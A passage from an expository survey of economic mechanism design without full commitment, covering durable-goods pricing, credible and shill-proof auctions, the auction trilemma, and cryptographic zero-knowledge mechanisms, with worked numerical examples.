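- whatever the designer does next must be the designer's best choice given the announced belief.

The last of these, the *sequential rationality* constraint, is the one that full commitment would remove. It also gives the designer a reason to remain partly ignorant of the agent's type. A mechanism that fits today's outcome closely to the agent's type must reveal more about that type, and the designer will use the information tomorrow.

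In the two-day sale with values from 0 to 1, the seller can gain by not knowing what the buyer chose. Doval and Skreta show that when the players are fairly patient, a clearance sale can earn the seller more than posting a price each day. Buyers in a clearance sale either pay a high price for certain delivery or take a chance of getting the item for less. With a discount factor of 0.8, the seller could offer certain delivery today for 0.46 or a 19 per cent chance of delivery at 0.38. If nobody gets the item, the seller cannot tell whether the buyer lost the lottery or never entered it. Tomorrow's best price is therefore 0.40 instead of 0.375, and total profit rises from 0.225 to about 0.226. The gain is tiny, but it contradicts Skreta's 2006 result that posted prices are always best, which came from a model where the seller sees the buyer's messages.

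Posted prices are again optimal when there is no deadline. In *Optimal mechanism for the sale of a durable good* (2020), Doval and Skreta study a buyer with two possible values and a seller who can keep making offers indefinitely. No mechanisms the seller could choose each period earn more than a sequence of posted prices, though rationing earns the same amount. A seller with full commitment would also post a price but keep it constant, while a seller without commitment changes the price as they learn from each period without a sale.

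All of this still requires some commitment. The seller must be unable to look inside today's mechanism, because a seller who could read the report of "high" would charge 2 with certainty. A simpler restriction can have some of the same effect. *Pre-auction strategic communication* (2026) studies a seller who hears from bidders before choosing the reserve price. If the seller must set the same reserve for everyone, bidders with high values are more willing to disclose them, because the seller cannot single them out for a higher price.

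### Offering an unsold item again

With several bidders, the seller can rely on competition even if nobody believes the reserve. This changes how much the seller loses without commitment and what a reputation can do.

McAfee and Vincent (1997), in *Sequentially Optimal Auctions*, considered a seller who posts a reserve but cannot promise never to offer an unsold item again. They found that as the time between auctions shrinks to zero, expected revenue falls to that of a single auction with no reserve. First-price and second-price auctions still bring in the same amount as each other. With many bidders, the seller's reserve approaches the one a committed seller would set, but it also seldom affects the price.

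Skreta let the seller use any mechanism but considered only two periods. When bidders look alike to the seller, the best choice is an ordinary first-price or second-price auction with a reserve that drops in the second period. The loss from lacking commitment is largest when players are moderately patient. This is also true of the two-day sale to one buyer, where profit is lowest, at 0.222, when the discount factor is two thirds.

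*Auctions with Limited Commitment* (Liu, Mierendorff and colleagues, 2019) gives the fullest answer for frequent auctions. It lets the seller hold second-price auctions indefinitely and finds the highest revenue in any equilibrium, including those in which bidders respond to the seller's past behaviour. For Ada and Ben, with values spread evenly between 0 and 100, that maximum is about 38, compared with 33 from an auction with no reserve and 42 from a binding reserve of 50. To get it, the seller opens with a reserve of 44, at which bidders with values above 67 bid immediately. The seller then gradually lowers the reserve towards zero.

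With three or more bidders, the seller does best to drop the reserve and sell immediately. A slowly falling reserve gives the seller a larger share of the gains from trade but delays the trade. For n bidders with uniform values and a fast-falling reserve, Liu and colleagues calculate that the benefit is proportional to 1/(n(n + 1)) and the loss from delay to (n − 1)/(n + 1)². With two bidders these are 1/6 and 1/9, so the delay is worthwhile, but with three they are 1/12 and 1/8, so it isn't. The seller loses little by dropping the reserve, because three bidders already compete hard. Revenue is 50 with no reserve, and a binding reserve of 50 would raise it only to about 53.

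A patient seller with one buyer can sometimes earn the full binding profit, but a seller with two bidders never can, because a collapse in prices does less harm to the second seller. The seller with one buyer would be left with almost nothing and will therefore give up a lot to avoid a collapse. The seller with two bidders could still hold an auction without a reserve, which is a decent way to sell. Once both bidders have stayed below a reserve of 50, keeping it there for ever earns nothing and abandoning it earns something, so no threat is harsh enough to stop the seller from abandoning it.

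Liu and colleagues (2023) extend the Coase conjecture, for stationary equilibria, to auctions in which values can be as low as the seller's own. They note that nobody has yet characterised the seller's best revenue without restricting the equilibria, the mechanisms or the number of periods.

### Starting again after the bids are in

The sellers in these auctions keep their word if somebody bids enough. *Auction Design Without Commitment* (Vartiainen, 2013) drops that assumption as well. An intermediary, such as an auction website, collects the bids and publishes a result. The seller may then refuse to hand over the item and start a new auction, as many times as they like and at no cost. Buyers may also walk away at any point.

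The seller's incentive to break the promise depends on how much the result reveals. After a sealed second-price auction, the seller has seen Ada's bid of 80 and would rather hold a new sale at 79 than accept the 60 she owes under the rules. If Ada expects this, she won't bid 80. A first-price auction has the same weakness, because her bid reveals her value to anyone who can work out her strategy.

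Ada and Ben are the last bidders in an ascending auction, which stops when Ben drops out at 60. The seller learns only that Ada's value is at least 60. Any new sale would be to Ada alone, and by Coase's reasoning a seller who can always start again has to sell to her at the lowest value she might have. That is 60, the price the auction has already reached, so the seller gains nothing by starting again.

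Vartiainen proves that only versions of the ascending, or English, auction have this property. Every other mechanism fails because the seller could improve on its outcome by running an ascending auction after seeing the result. The versions that have the property include eBay's format, in which bidders enter a confidential maximum and the website bids for them. The result fits the popularity of ascending auctions online, where websites could not force a seller to complete a sale. One survey from 2000 found that English auctions and their variants made up almost 90 per cent of online auctions. But ascending auctions also have other attractions, such as being easy to understand, so their popularity is weak evidence for this explanation.

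The proof also relies heavily on the intermediary's commitment. It would fail if the website told the seller that Ada's maximum was 80. Vartiainen replies that an intermediary does not own the item, gains little from a higher price and has a reputation to protect. The model also rules out private messages between the seller and individual bidders, and it requires the seller to make the same choice whenever the relevant information is the same. This last requirement excludes the equilibria based on a seller's record that Ausubel and Deneckere found.

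### Promises from a seller of unknown reliability

In the models so far, everyone knows how free the seller is to go back on a promise, but in practice the seller usually knows this better than the buyers do. In *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, Li (2026) asks whether a reliable party can benefit from its reliability if nobody else can see it.

Li's main example is a company that borrows from an investor. The company announces an interest rate r, and the investor chooses how much to lend. If the company defaults, a court hands its endowment to the investor. Lending an amount i costs the investor i + i²/2 and brings the company 2i. An investor who is sure of repayment lends r, which leaves the company with r − r². The company's best rate is therefore 50 per cent, for a gain of 0.25. But it will repay the r(1 + r) it owes only if its endowment is worth at least that much, so it needs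 an endowment of at least 0.75 to credibly promise 50 per cent. A company with an endowment of 0.24 can credibly offer at most 20 per cent, for a gain of 0.16.

When investors cannot tell the two companies apart, both earn 0.16. If an offer of 50 per cent persuaded investors that the company was strong, the weak company would make the same offer and default. The two also cannot settle on a common rate at which the weak one defaults, because the strong company could then offer a slightly lower rate. That rate would appeal only to a borrower who means to repay, so investors would recognise the strong company. This kind of competition rules out every arrangement in which reliability is rewarded.

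A public declaration reveals a contract's terms, but not how tempted the announcer will be to break them. According to Li, outside information helps only if it rules out the least reliable type, as a credit rating does for companies above its lowest band. The result depends on a standard but debatable assumption about how investors interpret unexpected offers, and it concerns a single transaction. Earlier work on long relationships found that private information about commitment does affect the terms.

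Distrust can also make a reserve price useless to a seller who would have honored it. *Auctions without commitment in the auto-bidding world* (2023) studies advertisers whose bids respond to the reserve they expect, whatever the auctioneer announces. In this setting, an auctioneer who believes bidders distrust the announcement does best to declare a reserve of zero.

### Where commitment adds nothing

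Limited commitment does not always leave the designer worse off. The best-known exceptions involve *evidence*, which people can show or withhold but cannot forge. *Mechanisms With Evidence* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2019) proves that in a class of such problems, a designer who cannot commit to anything does as well as one with full commitment.

For example, suppose an employer wants to pay each worker what they produce, which is equally likely to be 0 or 100, and its loss from paying the wrong amount is proportional to the square of the error. Every worker wants as much pay as possible. Half of the workers of each kind hold a certificate that proves their productivity. If the employer makes no promise, workers with a good certificate show it and get 100, and workers with a bad one hide it. Of those who show nothing, two thirds have no certificate and produce 50 on average, and one third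 are hiding bad certificates and produce 0. The employer pays them the average, about 33.

A binding promise would not help the employer. It could be useful only by persuading workers to show bad certificates, and they will do so only if it pays at least as much as silence. The employer would therefore still have to pay the two groups at least the same amount, and the best such amount is again 33. The employer's best response to silence is already the best policy. In the sale to one buyer, by contrast, the seller's best response to silence was to cut the price, which ruined the first day's sale.

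Hancart (2025), in *The (No) Value of Commitment*, gives a more general test. If the agent has finitely many strategies and the designer's payoff does not jump when the best mechanism changes slightly, commitment has no value. The sale to a buyer with a value of 1 or 2 fails this test because a buyer who would pay 2 refuses to pay 2.01, so a slight price increase sharply reduces the seller's revenue. Hancart also shows that the result on evidence relies on every type of agent ranking the designer's actions in the same way, or in exactly the opposite way. In Hancart's counterexample, the designer wants to promise a mild response to an agent who reveals damaging evidence. After seeing the evidence, however, the designer prefers the response that this agent likes least, so without a binding promise the agent withholds it.

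Sellers can also avoid the problem by leaving nothing to sell later. In *Selling Consumer Data under Limited Commitment* (2025), a data broker who can offer producers a full menu of contracts sorts them all immediately and earns the commitment payoff, however patient the parties are. A broker limited to simple contracts may earn anything from a low payoff to nearly the commitment payoff, depending on the equilibrium.

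Whitmeyer (2026), in *More Goods Means More Commitment*, finds that a seller with many goods can avoid the problem in a similar way. Suppose a buyer is equally likely to value each item at 1 or 3, independently of the others. A patient seller who negotiates over each item separately earns about 1 per item, as Coase would predict. But a hundred items together are worth close to 200 to almost every buyer. The seller can offer the whole collection today for a little less than that, and will seldom have to decide what to charge after a refusal. As the number of goods grows, revenue approaches 2 per item, the same as with full commitment.

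This works only if the collection grows quickly enough compared with the players' patience. If the seller can revise offers so often that buyers lose almost nothing by waiting, even with a large collection, a buyer who values each item at 3 can pass for one who values each at 1, and revenue falls back to 1 per item.

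## The case for rules that the designer has reason to follow

The sellers in these models take advantage of bidders after the bids are in, by cutting a price or starting again. A seller can also cheat during the auction, by lying to one bidder about what another has bid. Akbarpour and Li ask which auctions a seller would run honestly even when no bidder could detect such a lie. They look for rules that the designer has no wish to break, whereas the usual approach is to pick a good rule and then look for something that will bind the designer to it.

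### What a single bidder can detect

In Akbarpour and Li's *messaging game*, a seller promises to follow certain rules and then runs the auction by telephone. At each step the seller calls one bidder, gives them a message, such as "the price is now 50", and hears one of the replies the rules permit. The seller makes as many calls as necessary, then names a winner and collects the payments. Each bidder knows what was said on their own calls, whether they won and how much they paid, but nothing about anyone else's calls or payments.

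When the auction is over, Ada can compare her experience with the promised rules. Her experience has an *innocent explanation* if an honest seller would have treated her the same way for some set of values for the other bidders. A *safe deviation* is a departure from the rules that leaves every bidder with an innocent explanation, whatever the bidders' values are. Ada's explanation may contradict Ben's, since the two don't tell each other what they saw. A mechanism is *credible* if the seller expects to earn at least as much by following it as by any safe deviation.

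To put this formally, write S for the strategy of following the rules, S′ for any other strategy the seller might use, and oᵢ(S, t) for what bidder i observes when the seller plays S and the bidders' types are t. Then S′ is safe if, for every bidder i and every combination of types t, the others could have had some types t′₋ᵢ such that

oᵢ(S′, t) = oᵢ(S, (tᵢ, t′₋ᵢ)).

The mechanism is credible if, for every safe S′,

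E[R(S, t)] ≥ E[R(S′, t)],

where R is the seller's revenue and the average runs over the bidders' types. The bidders play their equilibrium strategies throughout.

The definition mirrors one that Hurwicz gave in 1972 for participants, who cheat when they misrepresent their own preferences in a way that looks legal. Here the auctioneer cheats by misrepresenting other people's preferences, and can do so before the final bill. In one of Akbarpour and Li's examples, an auctioneer passes a seller's price on to a buyer for a 10 per cent commission. If the seller asks for 100 dollars, the auctioneer can quote the buyer 120 and keep the 20-dollar difference, and neither the seller nor the buyer can tell.

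The model assumes that the seller never does anything a bidder could detect as a breach. A seller who has promised a first-price auction cannot collect the bids and start again, as Vartiainen's seller can. Courts or reputation still have to deter such breaches, so credibility reduces the need for outside enforcement but does not remove it. The public declaration also matters, because what a bidder sees has an innocent explanation only if the promised rules could have produced it.

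### Overcharging the winner

Suppose a bidder bids 100 dollars in a second-price auction and the next bid is 60. The seller can charge the winner 99. All the winner knows is that the price should equal the second-highest bid, and somebody might have bid 99. The losers pay nothing and notice nothing. The overcharge is therefore safe and profitable, and the second-price auction is not credible. (A stamp dealer in Connecticut admitted to doing something similar to a trusting customer, and *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions* (2021) tests the idea in a laboratory.)

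In a first-price auction, the winner pays their own bid, so they would notice if the seller charged more. The seller could sell to a different bidder without being detected, but selling to the highest bidder brings in the most money and is what the rules already require. This is what Vickrey meant by calling the first-price auction self-policing.

The harm from the overcharge depends on whether bidders foresee it. Suppose there are two bidders with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they trust the seller and bid their true values, the seller can double average revenue, from one third to two thirds, by inflating the second bid to match the first. But bidders who expect this will bid half their values, as in a first-price auction, and average revenue falls back to one third.

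In this simple symmetric case, then, a seller whom nobody trusts loses no revenue on average. But bidders no longer have a dominant strategy, so Ada again has to guess how Ben will bid. Akbarpour and Li point out that any equilibrium in which the seller safely breaks a promise can be turned into one in which the seller makes a different promise and keeps it. Here, a seller who will charge the winner's own bid anyway might as well announce a first-price auction.

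Vickrey's remedy was to have a trustworthy outsider handle the bids. Akbarpour and Li doubt that sellers can easily find one who is both neutral and hard-working. Running an auction takes effort that a contract cannot fully specify, so owners usually pay auctioneers a share of the price, which means that auctioneers also gain when bidders are overcharged. In January 2020, Christie's and Sotheby's took 25 per cent of the first part of the price and smaller shares of the rest, and eBay charged 10 per cent on most items, up to 750 dollars.

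### The auction trilemma

An auction is *static* if each bidder acts only once, knowing nothing about the others' actions. Sealed-bid auctions are static, which makes them quick to run and lets bidders submit their bids at different times. An auction is optimal if it earns the highest expected revenue when participation is voluntary and bidders play an equilibrium. Akbarpour and Li's main result is a trilemma in which an optimal auction can be any two of static, strategy-proof and credible, but not all three.

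| Optimal auction, with the best reserve | Static | Strategy-proof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | yes | yes | no |
| First-price | yes | no | yes |
| Ascending | no | yes | yes |

Each of these formats is also the only optimal auction with its pair of properties, under the following assumptions:

- each bidder knows their own value, and the values are independent draws from the same distribution;
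- the distribution is *regular*, which means that the expression v − (1 − F(v))/f(v) rises with v, where F(v) is the probability of a value no higher than v and f(v) is the density;
- only the winner pays.

The expression in the second assumption is the *virtual value*. It measures the seller's gain from selling to bidders with a value of v, after allowing for the discount this forces the seller to give bidders with higher values. For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the virtual value is 2v − 1. This is negative below 0.5, so the best reserve is 0.5.

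Earlier work had established the result for the second-price auction. The argument for the first-price auction starts from the seller's ability to overcharge. Suppose that in some static auction Ada's bid can win at a price of 60 or 70, depending on what Ben does. Whenever she ought to pay 60, the seller can charge her 70 and let her believe that Ben's action led to that price. A credible static auction must therefore attach a single price to each winning bid, which makes it a pay-as-bid auction. An optimal auction must also give the item to the bidder with the highest value, if that value reaches the reserve, and bidders with higher values must expect to pay more. The highest bid therefore wins, and the auction is a first-price auction. It is not strategy-proof, since Ada's best bid depends on Ben's.

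More static auctions are credible if losers can also pay. In what Akbarpour and Li call a *twin-bid auction*, each bid sets what the bidder pays if they win and what they pay if they lose, and the seller picks the winner that brings in the most money overall. This class includes first-price auctions with entry fees and auctions in which everyone pays their bid. Twin-bid auctions are not strategy-proof either, except in degenerate cases.

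A credible auction in which honesty is a dominant strategy requires the seller to gather information in stages. In an optimal strategy-proof auction, the winner pays the lowest value with which they would still have won. Suppose the seller asks Ada early whether her value is at least 80, and she says yes. If Ben's value is 60, she should pay 60, but the seller can pretend that Ben's value is 80 and charge her 80. To prevent this, all the values with which Ada might still win must lead to the same answer until her price is settled. An ascending auction has this property because bidders who are still in the running reveal only that they are willing to pay the current price.

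Akbarpour and Li prove that no other strategy-proof optimal auction gives the seller reason to follow the rules, apart from technical variations in how the seller breaks ties and makes a final offer. For each of the others, they construct a way for the seller to profit by breaking the rules without being detected. In some formats the seller has to start lying midway, because a bidder who has already answered a question may know that the rules now exclude certain outcomes.

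The result does not rank the three properties. Some online advertising auctions have to finish within milliseconds, so they can't use several rounds of bidding. Strategy-proofness matters most when bidders are inexperienced or might spy on each other, and credibility when they don't know who the other bidders are or insist on keeping their bids private.

### Fake bids in an ascending auction

An ascending auction is credible even though auctioneers are notorious for inventing bids. The trade calls these *chandelier bids*, because the auctioneer pretends to take them from the light fittings. In Akbarpour and Li's version, each bidder is alone on a telephone line, so the auctioneer can easily invent a rival.

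But an invented rival can drive the real bidder away. Suppose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the item is worth nothing to the seller, and only one bidder remains when the price reaches 0.6. The seller can stop there and collect 0.6. Billing the winner for 0.7 is not safe, because the winner has agreed only to 0.6. The seller would have to claim that somebody else has bid and ask the remaining bidder to go to 0.7. That bidder's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.6 and 1, so the chance of a yes is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. The expected revenue is 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.525, which is less than the certain 0.6.

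Smaller lies don't raise average revenue either. A fake bid that lifts the price to p yields p(1 − p)/0.4 on average, which falls as p rises above 0.5. Even a price of 0.61 would bring in only about 0.595.

The general proof starts from Ada's best plan in an ascending auction, which is to stay in until the price passes her value. This remains her best plan under any safe deviation, because she can leave whenever the price gets too high and never pays more than she has accepted. Suppose the seller had a profitable safe deviation. The seller could then announce it as the official rules. Bidders would behave as before, and the new auction would earn more than the old one. But the old auction was optimal, so no such deviation can exist.

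Akbarpour and Li call the ascending auction "credible because it is optimal", and it can lose that credibility when other rules would be better for the seller. If the seller in the example had promised to sell without a reserve and the last rival had left at 0.3, a fake bid of 0.5 would yield 0.5 × 0.5/0.7, or about 0.36, on average instead of 0.3. Sellers who promise a low reserve therefore have a reason to invent bids up to the best reserve, but not beyond it.

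Fake bids can also raise revenue if the distribution of values is not regular. Suppose each bidder's value is 4 with probability 0.7, 5 with probability 0.1 and 10 with probability 0.2. The best reserve is 4. But once the price has reached 5 and only one bidder, Ada, is left, her value is 10 with probability two thirds, so a fake bid that pushes the price to 10 brings in 6.67 on average instead of 5. Announcing at the start that the price will jump from 4 straight to 10 removes the incentive to make that fake bid.

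The seller needs different rules again when bidders are known to differ. For example, Ada's value a may be equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100, and Ben's value b anything between 0 and 200. Their virtual values are then 2a − 100 and 2b − 200, so the seller's best auction gives Ben the item only if his value exceeds Ada's by more than 50. In a *virtual ascending auction*, Ben's price stays 50 above Ada's. If Ada's value is 80 and Ben's is 120, Ben drops out when his price passes 120, and Ada wins and pays 70.

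The seller has turned down Ben, who would have paid 120. Now that Ben has quit, selling to him would be a detectable breach, because the rules bar a bidder who quits from winning. The seller could have stopped earlier and sold to Ben at 120 while he was still in, with the innocent explanation that Ada had quit. But at that point the seller expected about 124 from carrying on, because Ben's value could have been as high as 200. Akbarpour and Li prove that the virtual ascending auction is always credible when it is optimal, so a seller can credibly refuse a higher bid in favour of a lower one.

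Real auctioneers may still gain from chandelier bids, because a rival's bid for a painting can persuade Ada that it is worth more than she thought. This model excludes that effect by assuming that each bidder's value is private and independent.

### Correlated information and separate contracts

Dropping only the assumption that players' types are independent makes it harder to find an optimal auction that is credible. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in the 1980s that a fully committed designer can often exploit correlation among players' types to leave them no gain. For example, a buyer might hire two contractors whose costs are nearly always equal, ask each for their cost, pay that amount, and impose a large penalty if the reports disagree. Each contractor expects the other to be honest and so reports honestly, and the buyer pays no more than cost.

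But a buyer who hears the reports privately can tell each contractor that the other disagreed, and collect the penalties. Dequiedt and Martimort (2015) studied this kind of cheating before Akbarpour and Li did, in *Vertical Contracting with Informational Opportunism*. In their model, a manufacturer has a separate contract with each retailer and can misreport to one what it has learned from another. For example, it might exaggerate the efficiency of a retailer's competitors to get better terms.

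In the main model of the working-paper version, *Mechanism Design with Bilateral Contracting* (2008), the contracts are public. Each agent knows the rules that apply to everyone but sees only their own reports, so declaring the rules does not stop the principal from misreporting what the other agents said. Dequiedt and Martimort show that the principal can restrict attention to contracts that give it no reason to misreport. When the agents work on separate projects, a *sell-out contract* achieves this by making the principal's payoff independent of how much the agent produces. Correlation still helps the principal, but it no longer eliminates the agents' gains.

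They also remarked that second-price auctions run by an online platform "open doors to manipulations" and that first-price formats look more attractive. They considered only auctions in which all agents report at once, and under that restriction their condition is equivalent to credibility. Akbarpour and Li added sequential conversations, which brought the ascending auction into the analysis.

In their *Supplement to "Credible Auctions"* (2020), Akbarpour and Li confirm that Crémer and McLean's result does not extend to credible auctions, even with multiple rounds. They give a two-bidder case that meets the result's conditions but in which no credible auction takes the bidders' whole gain. If the designer uses only auctions in which honest bidders never regret taking part or telling the truth, a modified ascending auction is both optimal and credible under standard assumptions. Its final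 reserve depends on the prices at which the losers quit. Credible, strategy-proof optimal auctions also exist for some sales of several items, such as spectrum sales that cap how many licences go to existing operators.

### What the losers reveal

An ascending auction hides the winner's full value but reveals much about the losers. Losers may mind, because a seller who learns how much they would pay can use that information in later dealings. Nakamura and Okamoto (2026), in *Protecting Losers Undermines Auction Credibility*, show that a seller who charges second-price amounts cannot remain credible without this disclosure.

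In one example, three bidders have values of 100, 10 and 1 on a scale of whole numbers from 0 to 100. The first bidder should win and pay 10. The seller could learn this by starting at 100 and working down, asking each bidder whether their value is at least the current number. The questions stop at 10, so the seller never learns that the third bidder's value is 1. But the seller knows the winner's value before knowing the price, and can charge 100 by pretending that a rival's value was also 100. Working upwards removes this opportunity. But the third bidder then says yes at 1 and no at 2, which reveals a value of exactly 1, even though a value of 2 would have led to the same winner and price.

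Nakamura and Okamoto prove that the conflict is unavoidable with at least three bidders and three possible values, if the seller asks questions privately and does not randomise. Suppose the seller puts the first question that reveals anything to Ada. Two of her rivals might both have the highest possible value, in which case she would lose with any lower value and the price would be the same. Privacy therefore requires that all her lower values lead to the same answer, so the question can only separate the highest value from the rest. If Ada has the highest value, the seller knows this before learning the price, and can overcharge her.

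The result uses a weaker standard of credibility, which also appears in Akbarpour and Li. A mechanism is *prior-free credible* if no safe deviation raises revenue in some cases without lowering it in any. Even a mechanism that meets only this standard cannot hide how far losing values fall below the price. The ascending procedure meets it in Nakamura and Okamoto's setting as long as the seller has to sell.

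### Sellers who bid in their own auctions

A seller who cannot lie about what Ben bid may still be able to have a friend bid against Ada. Komo, Kominers and Roughgarden (2024) study these *shill bids* in *Shill-Proof Auctions*. In their model, real bidders may see everything that happens in an auction but cannot tell which other bidders are genuine.

An auction is *weakly shill-proof* if it has an equilibrium in which the seller does not gain on average by placing shill bids. It is *strongly shill-proof* if the seller would not gain even knowing everyone's values. The ascending auction with the best reserve is weakly shill-proof when the distribution is regular, for the same reason that fake bids lose money in the example above. It is not strongly shill-proof, because a seller who knew that Ada's value was 80 would have a shill bid the price up to just under 80.

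That knowledge doesn't help the seller in a *Dutch auction*, where the price starts high and falls until somebody bids. Any shill bid ends the auction and leaves the painting unsold. Komo and colleagues prove that, among optimal auctions in which everyone sees every action, only the Dutch auction with the best reserve is strongly shill-proof. In any other such format, a bidder can at some point signal interest without ending the auction. A shill can use this to make the competition look stronger or in effect raise the reserve, which is profitable for the seller under some combinations of bidders' values.

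For optimal auctions, strong shill-proofness implies credibility, and credibility implies weak shill-proofness, but the reverse implications do not hold in general. For example, a seller can run an ascending auction up to some price and then hold a sealed-bid second-price auction among the remaining bidders. This format is not credible, because the seller can misreport the sealed bids. But it can be weakly shill-proof if the switch comes late enough and very high values are rare, since a shill would then have little to gain and a good chance of winning the item by mistake. For some distributions of bidders' values, the format needs only a tiny fraction of the rounds of a full ascending auction.

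Komo and colleagues show that no auction in which each bidder acts only once can be optimal, weakly shill-proof and safe for honest bidders all at once, even if bidders act in turn and see some of the earlier bids. This extends the trilemma to a weaker standard of good behaviour by the seller.

Some sellers, or the marketplaces that host them, care more about finding the right buyer than about revenue. An ascending auction that starts from zero would always sell to the bidder with the highest value, but it gives the seller a reason to place shill bids up to the best reserve. Komo and colleagues find that an auction with public bidding can remove that reason under every regular distribution only if it works like a Dutch auction when all values are below that reserve. Fish auctions in Honolulu and Sydney and flower auctions in Istanbul work roughly this way. They open at an intermediate price,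 which rises if somebody bids and falls if nobody does.

### Bidders who would pay more than they bid

The first-price auction is credible only if the winner refuses to pay more than they bid. *Very Credible Auction* (Sornwanee, 2026) questions whether the winner would refuse. If Ada bids 40 for a painting she values at 80 and the seller then asks for 70, she can prove that the seller has broken the rules, but she is still better off paying 70 than walking away. The seller might also make the second offer under another name, or much later, so that she doesn't connect it with her bid. Sornwanee has in mind digital platforms that collect information from users and set prices long afterwards, perhaps through another company.

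In the model, bidders have values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and send the seller private messages. The seller then picks one bidder and makes them a take-it-or-leave-it offer at any price. The bidder accepts if the price is no higher than their value. A mechanism is *very credible* if it is an equilibrium of this game, so neither side depends on the other's promises about the price.

A first-price auction with several bidders fails this test because the seller can work out the winner's value from the winning bid and then demand all of it. Bidders who expect this will not bid in the usual way. An ascending auction, as in Vartiainen's model, reveals less about the winner's value. If Ada is the last bidder left at a price of 60, the seller's best single offer to her is still 60.

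Sornwanee solves the game only for one bidder, and finds that the price is always one half, whatever the bidder says. If different messages led to different prices, every type of bidder would send the message with the lowest price. Random prices don't help, because the seller will use only prices that are best against the types who send each message. With one bidder, the seller loses nothing, since a fully committed seller would also choose a price of one half.

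### How much real auctions publish

The case against the second-price auction depends on the seller dealing with every bidder in complete secrecy, which hardly any real seller does. Akbarpour and Li concede that if bidders announced their bids simultaneously and in public, the problem would be trivial, because any departure from the rules would be obvious. They call fully private communication a "tractable benchmark" and do not model the seller's reasons for publishing or hiding information.

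They do give reasons to think the benchmark is close to many real sales. Bidders at auction houses signal with winks and nods that others cannot see, or bid by telephone. Recent spectrum auctions in Ireland, the Netherlands, Austria and Switzerland kept the losing bids secret even after the sale. A mobile operator may not want rivals to know how much it values a band of spectrum. Organisers of procurement auctions often forbid bidders to confer, to prevent collusion. Online bidders may not know who the others are.

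Partial publication may not help much either. Auctions of art and wine usually reveal the final price but not the winner's name. If the seller inflates the second-highest bid, each loser can assume that another loser made it.

Akbarpour and Li also extend the definition to bidders who share information within groups after the auction. The seller then needs a single innocent explanation for each group, and can blame only people outside it. Credible auctions stay credible when bidders share more, so first-price and ascending auctions remain credible. But the second-price auction becomes credible only if all the bidders belong to one group. If even one bidder does not share, the seller can attribute a false bid to that person.

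Their reply is strong for auctions in which some losing bids stay secret, but it does not cover sellers who let every bidder follow the whole auction. *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (2023) examines what changes when any buyer can send a message to all the others, and describes earlier work that avoids the trilemma with cryptographic sealed bids. Publication also does not expose some departures from the rules. A shill's bid is published just as a genuine one is. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (2025), which allows for sellers with private costs, considers a seller who secretly offers one bidder a different deal that benefits them both, which leaves that bidder no reason to complain about the breach.

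## The case for committing to rules without disclosing them

A seller who publishes the rules may reveal more to bidders than it wants to. Suppose a buyer's value for an item is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the item costs the seller c. A price of p earns (p − c)(100 − p)/100 on average, which is highest at p = (100 + c)/2. A buyer who sees a price of 70 and knows what the seller believes about buyers can solve for c and find that the item cost 40.

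Canetti and colleagues begin with this problem. The cost may be a trade secret, and more complicated rules can reveal the seller's stock, its production capacity, or whether it is trying to maximise revenue or welfare. In a paper that first appeared in 2023 as *Zero-Knowledge Mechanisms* and was revised in June 2026, they ask whether a designer must disclose a mechanism to be committed to it. They conclude that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a designer can fix any mechanism, prove in advance that honesty is safe under it, and prove afterwards that the outcome followed from it, without ever showing anyone the rules.

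### Goethe's sealed note

The older remedy is a mediator whom both sides trust. The seller tells the mediator the price, and the buyer then states a value. If the value is at least as high as the price, the mediator reveals the price and the sale goes ahead. Otherwise, the mediator says only that the price is higher.

In a letter of 16 January 1797, which Tietzel and Moldovanu (1997) quote, Johann Wolfgang von Goethe proposed to commit to a price without disclosing it. He offered the Berlin publisher Vieweg an epic poem of about 2,000 lines, *Hermann and Dorothea*, and said he would send a sealed note stating his demand to a counsellor named Böttiger. Vieweg was to make an offer. If it was below the demand, Goethe would take back the note unopened and end the negotiation. If it was above, Vieweg would pay only the amount in the note.

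Moldovanu and Tietzel (1998), in *Goethe's Second-Price Auction*, point out that the sealed demand acts as a rival bid, making this a second-price auction with one buyer. Vieweg could do no better than offer what the poem was worth to him, and Goethe would then learn that figure. Moldovanu and Tietzel also ask of a secret price, "if it is secret, what is to stop the seller from reneging?" The note addressed this worry because once Böttiger had it, Goethe could not raise the demand after seeing the offer.

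But Böttiger, whom Canetti and colleagues describe as Goethe's lawyer, did not keep the secret. According to Conversable Economist's *How Goethe Turned a Publishing Negotiation into a Second Price Auction* (2020), he wrote to Vieweg that the bid could not be under 200 Friedrichs d'or, which were Prussian gold coins. Vieweg bid exactly 200, the amount in the note.

The leak probably cost Goethe no money on this sale. If the poem was worth more than 200 to Vieweg, he would have paid 200 without the leak too. But Goethe lost the information he wanted, because he could infer from an offer of 200 only that the poem was worth at least that much to Vieweg. The fee was already three or four times what popular authors usually got, but Vieweg may well have been willing to go higher, since he kept printing the book until 1830 without any further payment.

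### Replacing the mediator with two proofs

Canetti and colleagues replace the mediator with two tools from cryptography. A *cryptographic commitment* is a message that fixes a hidden value, so that the sender can later open it only to that value. It does the job of Goethe's sealed note, but the buyer can hold it without being able to read it. A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces its reader that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The protocol runs as follows:

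1. A public source draws a string of random bits that everyone can see.
2. The designer sends a cryptographic commitment to a full description of the mechanism, with a zero-knowledge proof that the mechanism is individually rational and strategy-proof. The players check the proof.
3. The players decide whether to take part and, if so, publicly report their types.
4. If the mechanism involves chance, the public source draws more random bits.
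5. The designer announces the outcome, with a zero-knowledge proof that the hidden mechanism produces this outcome from these reports and random bits. The players check this proof too.

The two proofs correspond to the checks players can make under open rules, one in advance and one in retrospect. Players still choose whether to take part and what to report, so a strategy that was dominant under the published version of the mechanism is still dominant here. Most earlier work that applied cryptography to auctions instead hid the bids and kept the rules public, and it usually had to give bidders extra moves.

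### A hidden price in two numbers

The simplest mechanism to hide is a single price. Suppose the price can be 0, 1, 2 or 3 dollars and the seller chooses 2. In binary, 2 is 10, so the first bit is 1 and the second is 0. All arithmetic is modulo 23, meaning only the remainder after dividing by 23 counts. The public draw has produced the numbers g = 2 and h = 3.

For each bit, the seller picks a secret exponent at random from 1 to 10. The seller raises h to that exponent if the bit is 1, and g if the bit is 0. With exponents of 4 and 5, this gives

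first bit: 3⁴ = 81, which leaves 12;
second bit: 2⁵ = 32, which leaves 9.

The seller sends the buyer the pair (12, 9), and the buyer then reports a value.

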